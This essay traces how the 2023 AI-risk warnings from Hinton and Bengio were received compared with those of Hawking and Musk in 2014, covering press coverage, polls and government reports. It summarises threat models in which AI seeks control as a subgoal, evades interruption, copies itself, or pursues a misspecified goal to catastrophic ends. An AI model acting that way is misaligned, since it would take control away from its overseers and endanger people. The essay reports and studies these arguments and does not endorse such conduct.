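Hinton also argued that machines that learn faster than people could become dangerous if they seek control. He expected people to let AI systems set their own subgoals because this makes the systems more efficient, and gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. In his interview with Lazarus, he compared a system seeking control to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon to make his mother pick it up. He also thought that if several AI systems competed, something like natural selection would favor the one that made the most copies of itself, and being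 nice to humans might not help it do so.

Bostrom had already described such "instrumental goals" in his book, as The New Yorker explained in 2015. Hinton told the same magazine in 2023 that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". His own research gave him an original reason to expect superhuman AI soon, but he took most of his reasons for fearing it from an existing debate. This fits the permission claim well, because if journalists took the argument about control more seriously in 2023 than in 2015, a new argument from Hinton was not the reason.

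### The terms of his exit

Hinton told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work. On the day the Times published this, he told Lazarus "I don't really have regrets". He said that working on AI may have turned out to be unfortunate, but that it had been "a wise decision at the time".

Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. He was 75 and found technical work increasingly hard. He wanted to praise Google's conduct, and said his praise would be "much more credible if I'm not there". He also said that employees of any organisation censor themselves, even when nobody tells them to. Two years later he told Bartlett that the main reason was his age, and that he had chosen the exact date so that he could talk freely at a conference run by MIT Technology Review. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety.

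Hinton gave up little by leaving Google. The company had paid $44 million for the business he founded with two students, and he told Bartlett that his children "have enough money" because he had worked at Google for ten years. He was close to retirement anyway, so his resignation is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. It mattered more because it removed a reason for him to stay silent. Hinton understood that listeners discount what an employee says, and he gave this as the reason his praise of Google would be more convincing now that he had left.

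Hinton said that Google had acted responsibly by withholding its chatbots for years, and that it released them only because Microsoft and OpenAI had forced it to compete. He blamed this competition for the danger and did not think anyone could stop the companies from competing. His praise for Google makes it harder to dismiss him as a man with a grudge.

That is why he never supported the pause letter, although he sometimes came close to its position. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, two days after the Times article, Hinton told the MIT Technology Review conference that it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it. He gave Metz a different reason for not signing, saying he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked at Google.

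### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio published his account in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. It is frank about how long he had ignored the arguments. He wrote it partly to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

Bengio had heard the case for worrying about AI roughly a decade earlier. David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, was already very concerned, but Bengio "didn't really pay too much attention", as he says in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and later led a working group on responsible AI for an international partnership. His concerns about AI in those years included discrimination and lethal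 autonomous weapons.

In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that people could lose control of a superhuman AI whose goals differ from theirs. Bengio writes that he understood this intellectually but had "not fully digested what it meant" for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would enjoy great benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for a machine so unlike the ones in his laboratory. In hindsight, he thinks he was "looking the other way".

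When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures. It was sometimes incoherent, which he took as a sign that it was still far from what psychologists call system 2, or slow and deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, though, he was impressed that it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method for adding system 2 abilities to neural networks. If scale alone had improved reasoning and research like his could improve it further, human-level AI might be near. He cut his estimate of how long it would take from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

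Bengio was also alarmed that anyone could cheaply adapt a harmless chatbot to a harmful purpose, and that programs such as AutoGPT had shown how easily a chatbot could become an agent that acts on the internet. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio wrote the essay some months after the events, and people tend to tidy up their reasons in hindsight, but its unflattering parts are easier to believe. He admits that he ignored a student and a book that he now thinks were right. Although he did not give up a job, he had built his "identity", as he told the BBC, on the idea that his work did good. He also warns that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking, and mentions his love for his 20-month-old grandchild. He reports the technical surprise first and the distress as its consequence, which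 suggests that emotion did not drive the change, although a sceptic could use the passage about his biases and his grandchild to argue that it did.

### The argument about rogue AIs

The reasoning in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the essay of 22 May, is more formal. Bengio starts with two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people, because it could pool the experience of its copies and read the whole internet. He draws three claims from them:

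1. Someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own, because researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers discover the principles of superintelligence.

The second claim follows almost directly from his definition of a potentially rogue AI as one that *could* behave catastrophically. He raises the objection that harm need not follow, and that researchers may learn to give AI the right goals. He answers that they have not done so yet, and that an AI much more powerful than people could turn a slight mismatch of goals into a large one.

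He then describes how a disaster might happen. The simplest way is for someone who wants to kill a great many people to build a rogue AI on purpose. Once the method was public and the hardware cheap, one such person would be enough. It could also happen by accident. If someone asked an AI to fix climate change without saying clearly what counts as harm, it might design a virus that kills much of the human population. He compares such systems to corporations, which society tells to maximise profit within the law, but which find loopholes or lobby to change the law.

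If the hypotheses are right, Bengio has shown that a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is. He addressed the probability later in 2023, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he asks experts to estimate four quantities. *A* is the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. If so, *B* is the probability that someone would deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic, and *C* the probability that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the probability that existing defences would then protect humanity. The risk is approximately

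A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D)

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two mistakes occurs, if they are independent. Someone who puts all four probabilities at 0.5 gets a risk of about 19 percent. Someone who chooses 0.1 for the first three and 0.9 for the defences gets about 0.2 percent. People can use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to settle who is right. Bengio adds that answering requires "background in multiple areas of expertise, not just in AI", and so concedes much of Ballantyne's point about trespassing experts.

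### Timelines and probabilities

Both men's forecasts moved a long way in a short time.

| When he held the view | Who | Time until AI matches or surpasses people |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hinton | no sooner than 2070 |
| before his change of mind, as he recalled in 2023 | Hinton | 30 to 50 years or longer |
| May 2023 | Hinton | "maybe 20 years, maybe five years" (2028 to 2043) |
| June 2025 | Hinton | 10 to 20 years (2035 to 2045) |
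| before ChatGPT, as he recalled in 2023 | Bengio | decades to centuries, or 20 to 100 years |
| 2023 | Bengio | 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In June 2025 Hinton was talking about superintelligence, which he defined as better than people at almost everything. In the August essay, Bengio had 90 percent confidence in his range of years for human-level AI, while in his FAQ he gave the same range with 95 percent confidence for superhuman AI. He did not calculate these percentages, which express how sure he felt.

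The earliest date in either 2023 forecast is 2028, and neither forecast can be proven wrong before 2043. The older forecasts are easier to judge because both men abandoned them. They had spent their careers in the field and still did not foresee how well chatbots would work, so their new dates deserve some caution too, but their known mistake was to expect too little of AI. Although AI improved over the next two years, Hinton's June 2025 range for superintelligence began seven years later than his 2023 range. He told Bartlett that it might come sooner, or take 50 years if training on human data kept AI from becoming much smarter than humans. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that AI would be much smarter than people, and the headline of QOSHE's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026) adds "and soon".

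Hinton's probabilities of disaster are even less precise. When Lazarus asked him in 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, he said he did not want to give a number. Pressed, he offered what he called a "very sloppy" version of Pascal: if there are two alternatives and you understand very little, say 50 percent. That rule would give 50 percent for almost anything, so the figure is not specific to AI. The publicity for his interview with Bartlett, The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), advertises "a real 20% chance" of human extinction, but in the interview he said he was "agnostic". When he was slightly depressed, he thought people were "toast", and when he was cheerful, he thought they would find a way.

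Hinton's position has been steadier than his numbers, and the fall from 50 to 20 percent should not be read as growing optimism. In 2023 he spoke of "huge uncertainty" in U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, and said that people might be able to keep AI benevolent, "but maybe not". In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called anyone certain of either outcome "crazy" and said that the uncertainty was itself a reason for research on staying in control. This claim is more modest than the one many people associate with him, and easier to defend.

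### How far the two warnings were independent

In his essay of 22 May, three days before Hinton's Cambridge talk, Bengio wrote that copies of an AI can pool their experience, and he supported this with published research on distributed training. He therefore did not take the point from the talk, although his August essay credits it with explaining "nicely" why AI with human-level principles would automatically become superhuman, and his FAQ also refers readers to Hinton's arguments.

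Bengio may still have got the idea from Hinton, who had explained it to the BBC on 2 May and at the MIT Technology Review conference the next day, and could have mentioned it privately at any time. But training neural networks was Bengio's field, so he could check the argument for mistakes, as Goldman's standard requires.

There is a better case that the rest of Bengio's reasoning was independent of Hinton's. Bengio shortened his timeline because of progress in AI reasoning, the problem he was working on, whereas Hinton was thinking about energy use and analog hardware. Bengio worried more about people deliberately misusing AI, and proposed regulation and international oversight. Hinton told the May 2023 conference that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" but did not. Bengio's warning therefore deserves more weight than an echo of Hinton's would, but less than a fully separate finding,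 because the same chatbots had surprised them both.

Hinton and Bengio have since recommended nearly opposite remedies. In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control (Fortune, 2025). He said developers should make AI care about people instead of trying to dominate it, and he used the mother and baby from his 2015 conversation as a model for safe AI. Bengio had written in May 2023 that AI systems "should not be like us at all" and that the safest kind he could imagine would have no agency. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI of this kind, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio's decision to redirect his research is better evidence of sincerity than Hinton's full-time warnings, because Hinton was retired when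 he began giving them.

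## The earlier warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk

In 2014, nine years before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, Hawking and Musk publicly warned that AI might threaten human existence. Some people took them seriously, although people often say that nobody did. Newspapers reported their remarks widely, Twitter users began to associate AI with extinction, and President Barack Obama brought up Musk's concern in an interview. AI researchers were much less impressed, and governments accepted the researchers' view that superhuman machines were decades away.

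### What Hawking and Musk said

The idea that AI might kill everyone already had a slightly comic reputation. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed British newspaper articles from 2007 to 2023 that mentioned both AI and existential risk. She recalls that when the Astronomer Royal, a Cambridge philosopher and a co-founder of Skype set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies".

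The first warning of 2014 was *Stephen Hawking*, an article that four scientists published in The Independent on 1 May in response to *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman AI. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but might be "our worst mistake in history".

They argued that no law of physics makes the human brain the best possible computer. A machine cleverer than people could repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had realised in 1965. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders. They wrote that people would not just reply "call us when you get here" if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, yet people were treating AI in roughly that way. They wanted more research on the risks, which they said hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing.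 Bengio's essay on rogue AIs, nine years later, starts from nearly the same premise about brains and machines.

One of the four, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, was already an AI expert. He had co-written a leading textbook on AI, and he later wrote the book whose draft Bengio read in 2019. The others were physicists: Hawking, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate also at MIT. The Independent's editors put only Hawking in the headline.

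A blog post called *We should take Skynet seriously* had quoted a version of the article on 22 April, so that version had been online for at least nine days. Hawking may not have been the main author, and may have contributed mainly his fame. In *Transcendence trailer* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström guessed that Tegmark had initiated and written the article, because it closely resembled an earlier one of Tegmark's.

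Musk's warnings were briefer. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. When an audience member asked him about AI at an MIT conference on 24 October, he said it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* reports that he also said he was "increasingly inclined" to favour some national or international regulatory oversight, and that he compared AI researchers to the man in the story who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it.

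Musk also said in 2014 that something "seriously dangerous" might happen within five years, or ten at most. Nothing on the scale he feared happened in the first five years. *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* (Lambert, 2023) presents this forecast alongside the new warnings.

Hawking gave his best-known warning about AI on 2 December 2014, when a BBC reporter asked him about the new software he used to speak. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He expected it to redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", but said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help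 them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them.

Musk was answering a question from the audience, and Hawking was answering one about his software, just as Hinton would later answer one from CBS. None of them was presenting a case for the claim. Each time, reporters had a striking phrase from a famous man, which was enough for a headline in 2014.

### How much the warnings were worth as evidence

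Neither Hawking nor Musk had done research on AI, and neither was giving up a more hopeful view he had been known for. In the worked example of how much a warning should change a listener's beliefs, they are closer to the outsider who warns habitually than to the insider who reverses himself.

Hawking had nothing obvious to gain from his warning. Musk's interests were mixed. He had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious, so his warning could seem to go against his financial interests, but he had made his name and fortune elsewhere. In December 2015 he and others announced the founding of OpenAI, with $1 billion in promised funding. A cynic could say he had talked up a danger and then offered to manage it, much as critics said of Sam Altman in 2023.

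The two warnings were not fully independent of each other either. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), Musk, Hawking, Russell and Nick Bostrom were all advisers to the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. In his August tweet, Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*. A listener applying Goldman's standard would ask whether Musk could have noticed a mistake in Bostrom's argument, and Musk's remarks do not suggest that he had looked for one.

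### How AI researchers answered

Several AI researchers soon disagreed. In November 2014 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people had confused real progress on one part of AI with the much harder task of building a machine with a will of its own. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. LeCun told Popular Science early that year that most people who worried about a superintelligent machine removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists.

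The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives an annual "Luddite" award to people it accuses of holding back technology. It gave the 2015 award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, and had named Hawking and Musk among them.

The field's professional bodies took a similar line when the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, reprints many of the replies. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, an idea that he said "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" had promoted in the media. Sven Koenig, for the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery,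 complained that reporters featured "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun their award less than three years later.

These replies contain two objections, that Hawking and Musk were the wrong people to ask and that superhuman AI was too far off to worry about, whoever gave the warning. A warning from someone more qualified could address the first objection, but only progress in AI, or a new argument about its speed, could address the second.

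The first objection, about "non-AI disciplines," was weaker than it looked in 2014, because Russell, an AI researcher, had signed the May article. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, complained about the news coverage and surveyed his colleagues to show that few of them shared Bostrom's expectations. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had missed why Bostrom's book was influential, which was its explanation of the danger, not its surveys of when AI might arrive.

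The objection about timing was stronger. Hinton would have agreed with it in 2015, when he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. When Lambert asked him in 2023 why that date had not been alarming enough, Hinton replied that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetimes than about what comes later. In 2015, Hinton was an eminent insider who shared the outsiders' doubts about control but saw no reason to sound an alarm.

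People who had worried about AI since the 2000s noticed that sceptics changed their standard objection after Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates spoke out. Sceptics used to say that only cranks on the internet had such worries, but now they said that no real experts did. If that account is fair, the celebrities made the subject somewhat more respectable, but answering the new objection would take an expert such as Hinton.

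### The open letter of January 2015

All three future laureates signed a public letter about AI in January 2015, alongside Hawking and Musk. The Future of Life Institute had organised the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, around a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories recommended more research to make sure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want.

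An attached document described the research they had in mind. Some of it concerned jobs, law, and the ethics of driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Some was engineering research on how to prove that a program meets its specification, protect it against attack, and keep it under human control. A section on the longer term discussed the possibility that people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

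The laureates could sign the letter without believing that extinction was likely, or even a serious possibility, so it was not an early warning from them. LeCun's signature is the best evidence of this, since he thought then, as he did in 2023, that fears of an AI takeover were misplaced. Because both believers and sceptics signed the letter, a signature reveals little about what the signatory believed. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, by contrast, explicitly mentioned extinction, and LeCun did not sign it.

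Other researchers made the same distinction. In the submission that dismissed superintelligence, Smith called for a new, publicly funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI told the White House that it would be important "over the very long term" to build AI that shares its users' values. Alex Kozak, writing for Google's research company X, recommended work on problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from covering up a mess instead of removing it, because solving them would improve real products. By 2016, specialists considered safety research respectable as long as nobody justified it by predicting the end of the world.

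Musk, one of the outsiders, helped fund research of this kind, promising the institute $10 million a few days after the letter appeared.

Press accounts can confuse this letter with a second one, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Nerlich begins her account of 2015 with Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists asking for that ban, but the newspaper report she quotes dates from August. The second letter concerned machines that an army would use deliberately, not machines that escape control.

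### How far the warnings spread

The best study of the public response is Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020). They collected Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and looked for when significant numbers of users began to link AI with risk. They interpreted the data with a 1980s theory called the social amplification of risk, which holds that people learn of most dangers through others. Scientists, journalists and campaigners strengthen or weaken signals about a danger as they pass them on. The resulting alarm can have effects, such as demands for regulation, that go far beyond any direct harm.

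Researchers often use the theory to study the aftermath of accidents such as the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant, but AI had produced no comparable accident. Neri and Cozman found that the risk Twitter users associated with AI was mostly existential, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed it to the public positions of experts rather than to actual disasters, and they call these experts "the real movers" of the perception of AI risk so far. They also count new institutes and companies, and the White House's work on AI, among the secondary effects.

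The dates fit, since Musk spoke at MIT in October 2014 and Hawking to the BBC in December. The May 2014 article, the only one of these warnings co-written by an AI researcher, came well before the rise. But most of the evidence is timing, and the absence of disasters does not rule out other causes, such as the publication of *Superintelligence* that summer or improvements in AI itself. The paper acknowledges that tracing how the message spread would require a further study of the network of users. A tweet linking AI with extinction also does not show that its writer believes in the danger, since some of those tweets will have been jokes.

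Much depends on whom they mean by "experts". A description of Neri's later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, gives Hawking and Musk as examples of the "prominent public figures" who shaped fears of AI. By that standard, an expert is someone the public recognises as an authority. *Tweeting AI* (2017), another study of Twitter, used a narrower definition and compared ordinary users with people on a hand-compiled list of AI specialists. Few of those whose warnings caused the alarm in 2014 would belong on such a list.

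Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, describes much the same people less flatteringly, as "expanding experts" who are eminent in other fields but whose knowledge of AI "remains questionable". Ballantyne makes the same complaint about trespassing. Galanos followed their statements from 2014 to 2018 through the press and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI experts were largely missing from the debate and recommended bringing them into policymaking. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent AI experts, joined the debate in 2023 and sided with the outsiders.

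Journalists at the time openly respected Hawking and Musk. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* observed that when a technological pioneer such as Musk worries about AI, "the world listens". In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* described the media as "buzzing" with concern after the two men's comments. *Risks of AI*, by the market research firm Emerj, says the subject reached the mainstream, "or close to it", in 2015, but that the public did not yet take it very seriously.

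Judging by article counts, interest rose later in newspapers than on Twitter. Nerlich found more than 2,000 English-language articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk", and saw a real increase only from about 2017. The phrase is jargon, which may explain the delay, since a reporter could cover Hawking's 2014 interview without using it. In the British articles she examined, Musk's name does appear more often from 2015, along with those of Bostrom and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal.

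### Public worry before Hinton spoke

In April 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. About 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. When the university repeated the question in late January 2023, 55 percent were.

The second poll took place about two months after ChatGPT's release and nearly two months before Hinton's CBS interview and the pause letter. Most Americans already said they were worried before either laureate had issued a warning. With only two readings, nobody can tell whether the rise came gradually over eight years or in the few weeks after ChatGPT's release. The polls also cannot measure the effect of Hawking's and Musk's warnings, because the first poll came after them.

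They do rule out the possibility that Hinton and Bengio alarmed a public that had never given the matter much thought. The claim that the two men gave others permission to talk about AI risk concerns journalists and officials, who may have been more afraid of looking foolish than the public was. If so, the laureates allowed them to discuss openly what many people already feared.

### What governments did in 2016

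British MPs and the White House each published a report on AI on 12 October 2016. Both knew about the warnings but gave them little weight.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee explains in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) that it began its inquiry because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It does not mention Hawking as a reason, but in the introduction it quotes "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" on the mistake of dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. The "others" include Russell, the only one of the quoted authors who worked on AI.

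The committee's chapter on ethics covers testing, transparency, bias, privacy and legal liability. It includes one idea from the debate about control, a "kill switch" that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were reportedly working on. This code would let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid being interrupted. The MPs treated this as a problem of checking that software works as intended.

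The committee took more interest in the institutes that study existential risk than in the risk itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence, and the MPs cited that institute and the Cambridge centre as examples of British intellectual leadership. Four such organisations jointly proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The committee did recommend a standing commission on AI, but the innovation charity Nesta had also asked for one, and the MPs wanted it to address the nearer problems in their chapter on ethics. By 2016, then, people who worried about extinction could give evidence in Parliament, provided that they discussed other subjects. Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, introduced the report by saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government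 thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

The White House National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape control and leave humans "extinct at worst". It calls this a long-standing theme of science fiction that "some influential industry leaders" had recently brought to attention, and concludes that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

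They gave two reasons. First, they agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI as capable as a person across all mental tasks was at least decades away. Second, they argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. They thought that working on today's security, privacy and safety problems would be the best preparation for the more extreme ones.

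The second argument is good if the danger is remote. It weakens as the danger gets closer, because some measures, such as the halt the pause letter called for, make sense only to people who share the fear. The argument therefore depends on the forecast, which was less settled than the word "consensus" implies. The officials themselves cited a survey in which half of the researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and they mentioned expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

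Obama's own comments followed the same reasoning. In an interview with Wired, which MIRI quotes, he said he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He also mentioned "folks like Elon Musk who are concerned about the superintelligent machine", and thought it prudent to watch for signs that general intelligence was coming. If it was three or five decades off, he said, later generations would see it coming. Obama declined to act because he thought there was plenty of time. Since a president could discuss the subject calmly and mention Musk by name, it is hard to argue that Musk had failed to make it respectable.

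Officials still held this view two years later. *Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post from the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, quotes a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The blogger objected that Hawking, Musk and Gates had thought otherwise, still relying on the same famous outsiders as in 2015.

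### The two episodes compared

| | Hawking and Musk, 2014–2015 | Hinton and Bengio, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in AI | none as researchers, though Russell co-signed the May article | helped to invent the methods behind the new systems |
| Personal interest | none obvious for Hawking; Musk invested in AI and co-founded OpenAI | Hinton had left Google; Bengio worked at a university |
| Reversal of view | no | yes, mainly about how soon AI might surpass people |
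| Response of specialists | mostly dismissive of superintelligence, but in favour of safety research | divided, with LeCun opposed and many researchers signing the May statement |
| State of the technology | Siri, self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Official response | reports two years later that set the danger aside | £100 million for a British AI safety taskforce by June 2023 |

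Fame cannot explain why officials responded differently to the two pairs of men, because Hawking and Musk were far better known than Hinton and Bengio. If having no personal stake were enough to explain it, Hawking would have been more persuasive.

The remaining differences between the earlier warnings and those of 2023 are hard to separate. Hinton and Bengio reversed their views because AI had improved, so there is no case in which the leading insiders changed their minds without that improvement. Specialists also responded differently at least partly because AI had improved.

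Two cases suggest that the technology mattered more than the speaker's expertise. Russell, an insider, warned about the older technology, but the headline featured Hawking. Musk, an outsider, warned again after GPT-4 by signing the pause letter, which made news around the world. The evidence is limited, because Russell was neither famous nor changing his mind, and Bengio also signed the pause letter. Officials in 2016 had rejected the warning mainly because of its timing. By 2023 they had two new reasons to reconsider, which had emerged within six months of each other: a chatbot that anyone could try, and two experts who had brought their own forecasts forward by decades.

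## How news reports used the award winners' names

Reporters could quote many people who were warning about AI in the spring of 2023. On 2 May, the Associated Press called sounding alarms "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era", then set Hinton and other insiders apart from Musk, Chomsky and Kissinger. Journalists that month introduced the laureates differently from the celebrities, but they were less likely to explain the laureates' arguments. Some newspapers had been writing about extinction before Hinton resigned.

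### Insiders and celebrities

A day after the news of Hinton's resignation, the Associated Press wrote that insiders' concerns were "attracting particular attention". Nobody yet had a theory about his influence to defend, so this is good evidence of how journalists saw things at the time. But reporters help decide who gets attention, so they were partly describing their own choice. The same article quotes Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February. She said in April that "the chatbot moment" had made AI a national and international conversation. Hinton's resignation was not yet public, so people were already talking about AI without him.

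The academic Brigitte Nerlich noticed the same distinction a few weeks later. In her survey of British newspapers, she summed up 2017 and 2018 as years of warnings from "specialists" and "experts", and 2023 as the year when "insiders warn". She called Hinton a "new player" but reserved "THE major players" for ChatGPT, OpenAI and Sam Altman.

Celebrities still appeared in news reports alongside the laureates. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, published on 31 May, is about Bengio but also quotes Musk, who put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at "close to zero but not impossible".

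### The nickname before the award

The New York Times announced Hinton's resignation under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". A shortened copy of the article appears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The Times wrote that Hinton had "nurtured the technology at the heart of chatbots" for half a century and had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics". At that point in the article, it attributed the warning of a possible risk to humanity to "tech's biggest worriers" and not to Hinton.

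Other outlets also led with the nickname. The Daily Beast's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Quits Google With a Dire Warning* covers the story in one paragraph under the label "Doomscroll". Hamilton's (2023) longer article for the Associated Press and Fortune, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, goes through Hinton's concerns one by one.

| Report in May 2023 | First description of the speaker in the text | Turing Award | What readers learn about the danger |
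|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast on Hinton | "one of the leading voices in artificial intelligence" | not mentioned | AI is improving quickly, and bad actors may use it |
| Associated Press on Hinton, 2 May | "a pioneering researcher and the so-called 'Godfather of AI'" | near the end | AI may soon be more intelligent than people, and bad actors may use it |
| Hamilton on Hinton, 4 May | "an award-winning computer scientist" and "godfather" | not named | why AI may learn faster than people |
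| BBC on Bengio, 31 May, first version | one of the "godfathers" | in a sentence about LeCun | AI developed faster than he expected |
| Fortune on Bengio, 31 May | one of three "godfathers" | second sentence | armies might misuse AI |

The Turing Award is not the main credential in any of these five articles, though they are not a representative sample. Most readers would have learned that Hinton or Bengio had helped create the technology before they learned, if they ever did, that he had won the highest prize in computer science. An inventor's warning is easier to understand than a prizewinner's, but it also encourages the mistake that Ballantyne describes, because readers may assume that whoever invented a technology can predict its effects on society.

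Hamilton's article shows that a short news report could explain part of the argument. It covers Hinton's comparison between the connections in a brain and those in a chatbot, and his point that AI systems can share what they learn almost instantly. But on the question of what machines smarter than people would do, Hamilton discusses election interference and Vladimir Putin's use of robots in war. He leaves out Hinton's reason for thinking that an AI might seek control, which the argument needs to connect smarter machines to extinction.

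In a radio interview with Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker late in 2023, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton had time to explain why an AI might seek control and how it might learn so fast. People who had only read the news in May had mostly seen his conclusion and his nickname, without that argument.

### What researchers have counted

The study closest to the question is Horváthová's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025). She searched British newspapers for articles about existential risk from AI published in the six months from ChatGPT's release to 30 May 2023, defining the risk broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. She found 423 articles and kept 196, from 33 newspapers. Publication peaked in May, when Hinton resigned, but AI executives also met with the British and American governments that month. Her search ended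 on the day the Statement on AI Risk appeared, so it missed most of the coverage of the statement.

Most of the 196 articles mentioned the risk only in passing. Horváthová chose five for close reading and found that they tended to present it "as a quote from some person of influence" and then change the subject. She names Altman, Musk and Hinton as frequently cited, but does not count how often each appears. She also says she opposes the focus on distant dangers, which could have affected her choice and reading of the articles. Still, her finding about quotations fits the reports in the table. It also helps explain why a famous name mattered, since an article that consists largely of a quotation needs a speaker readers will take seriously.

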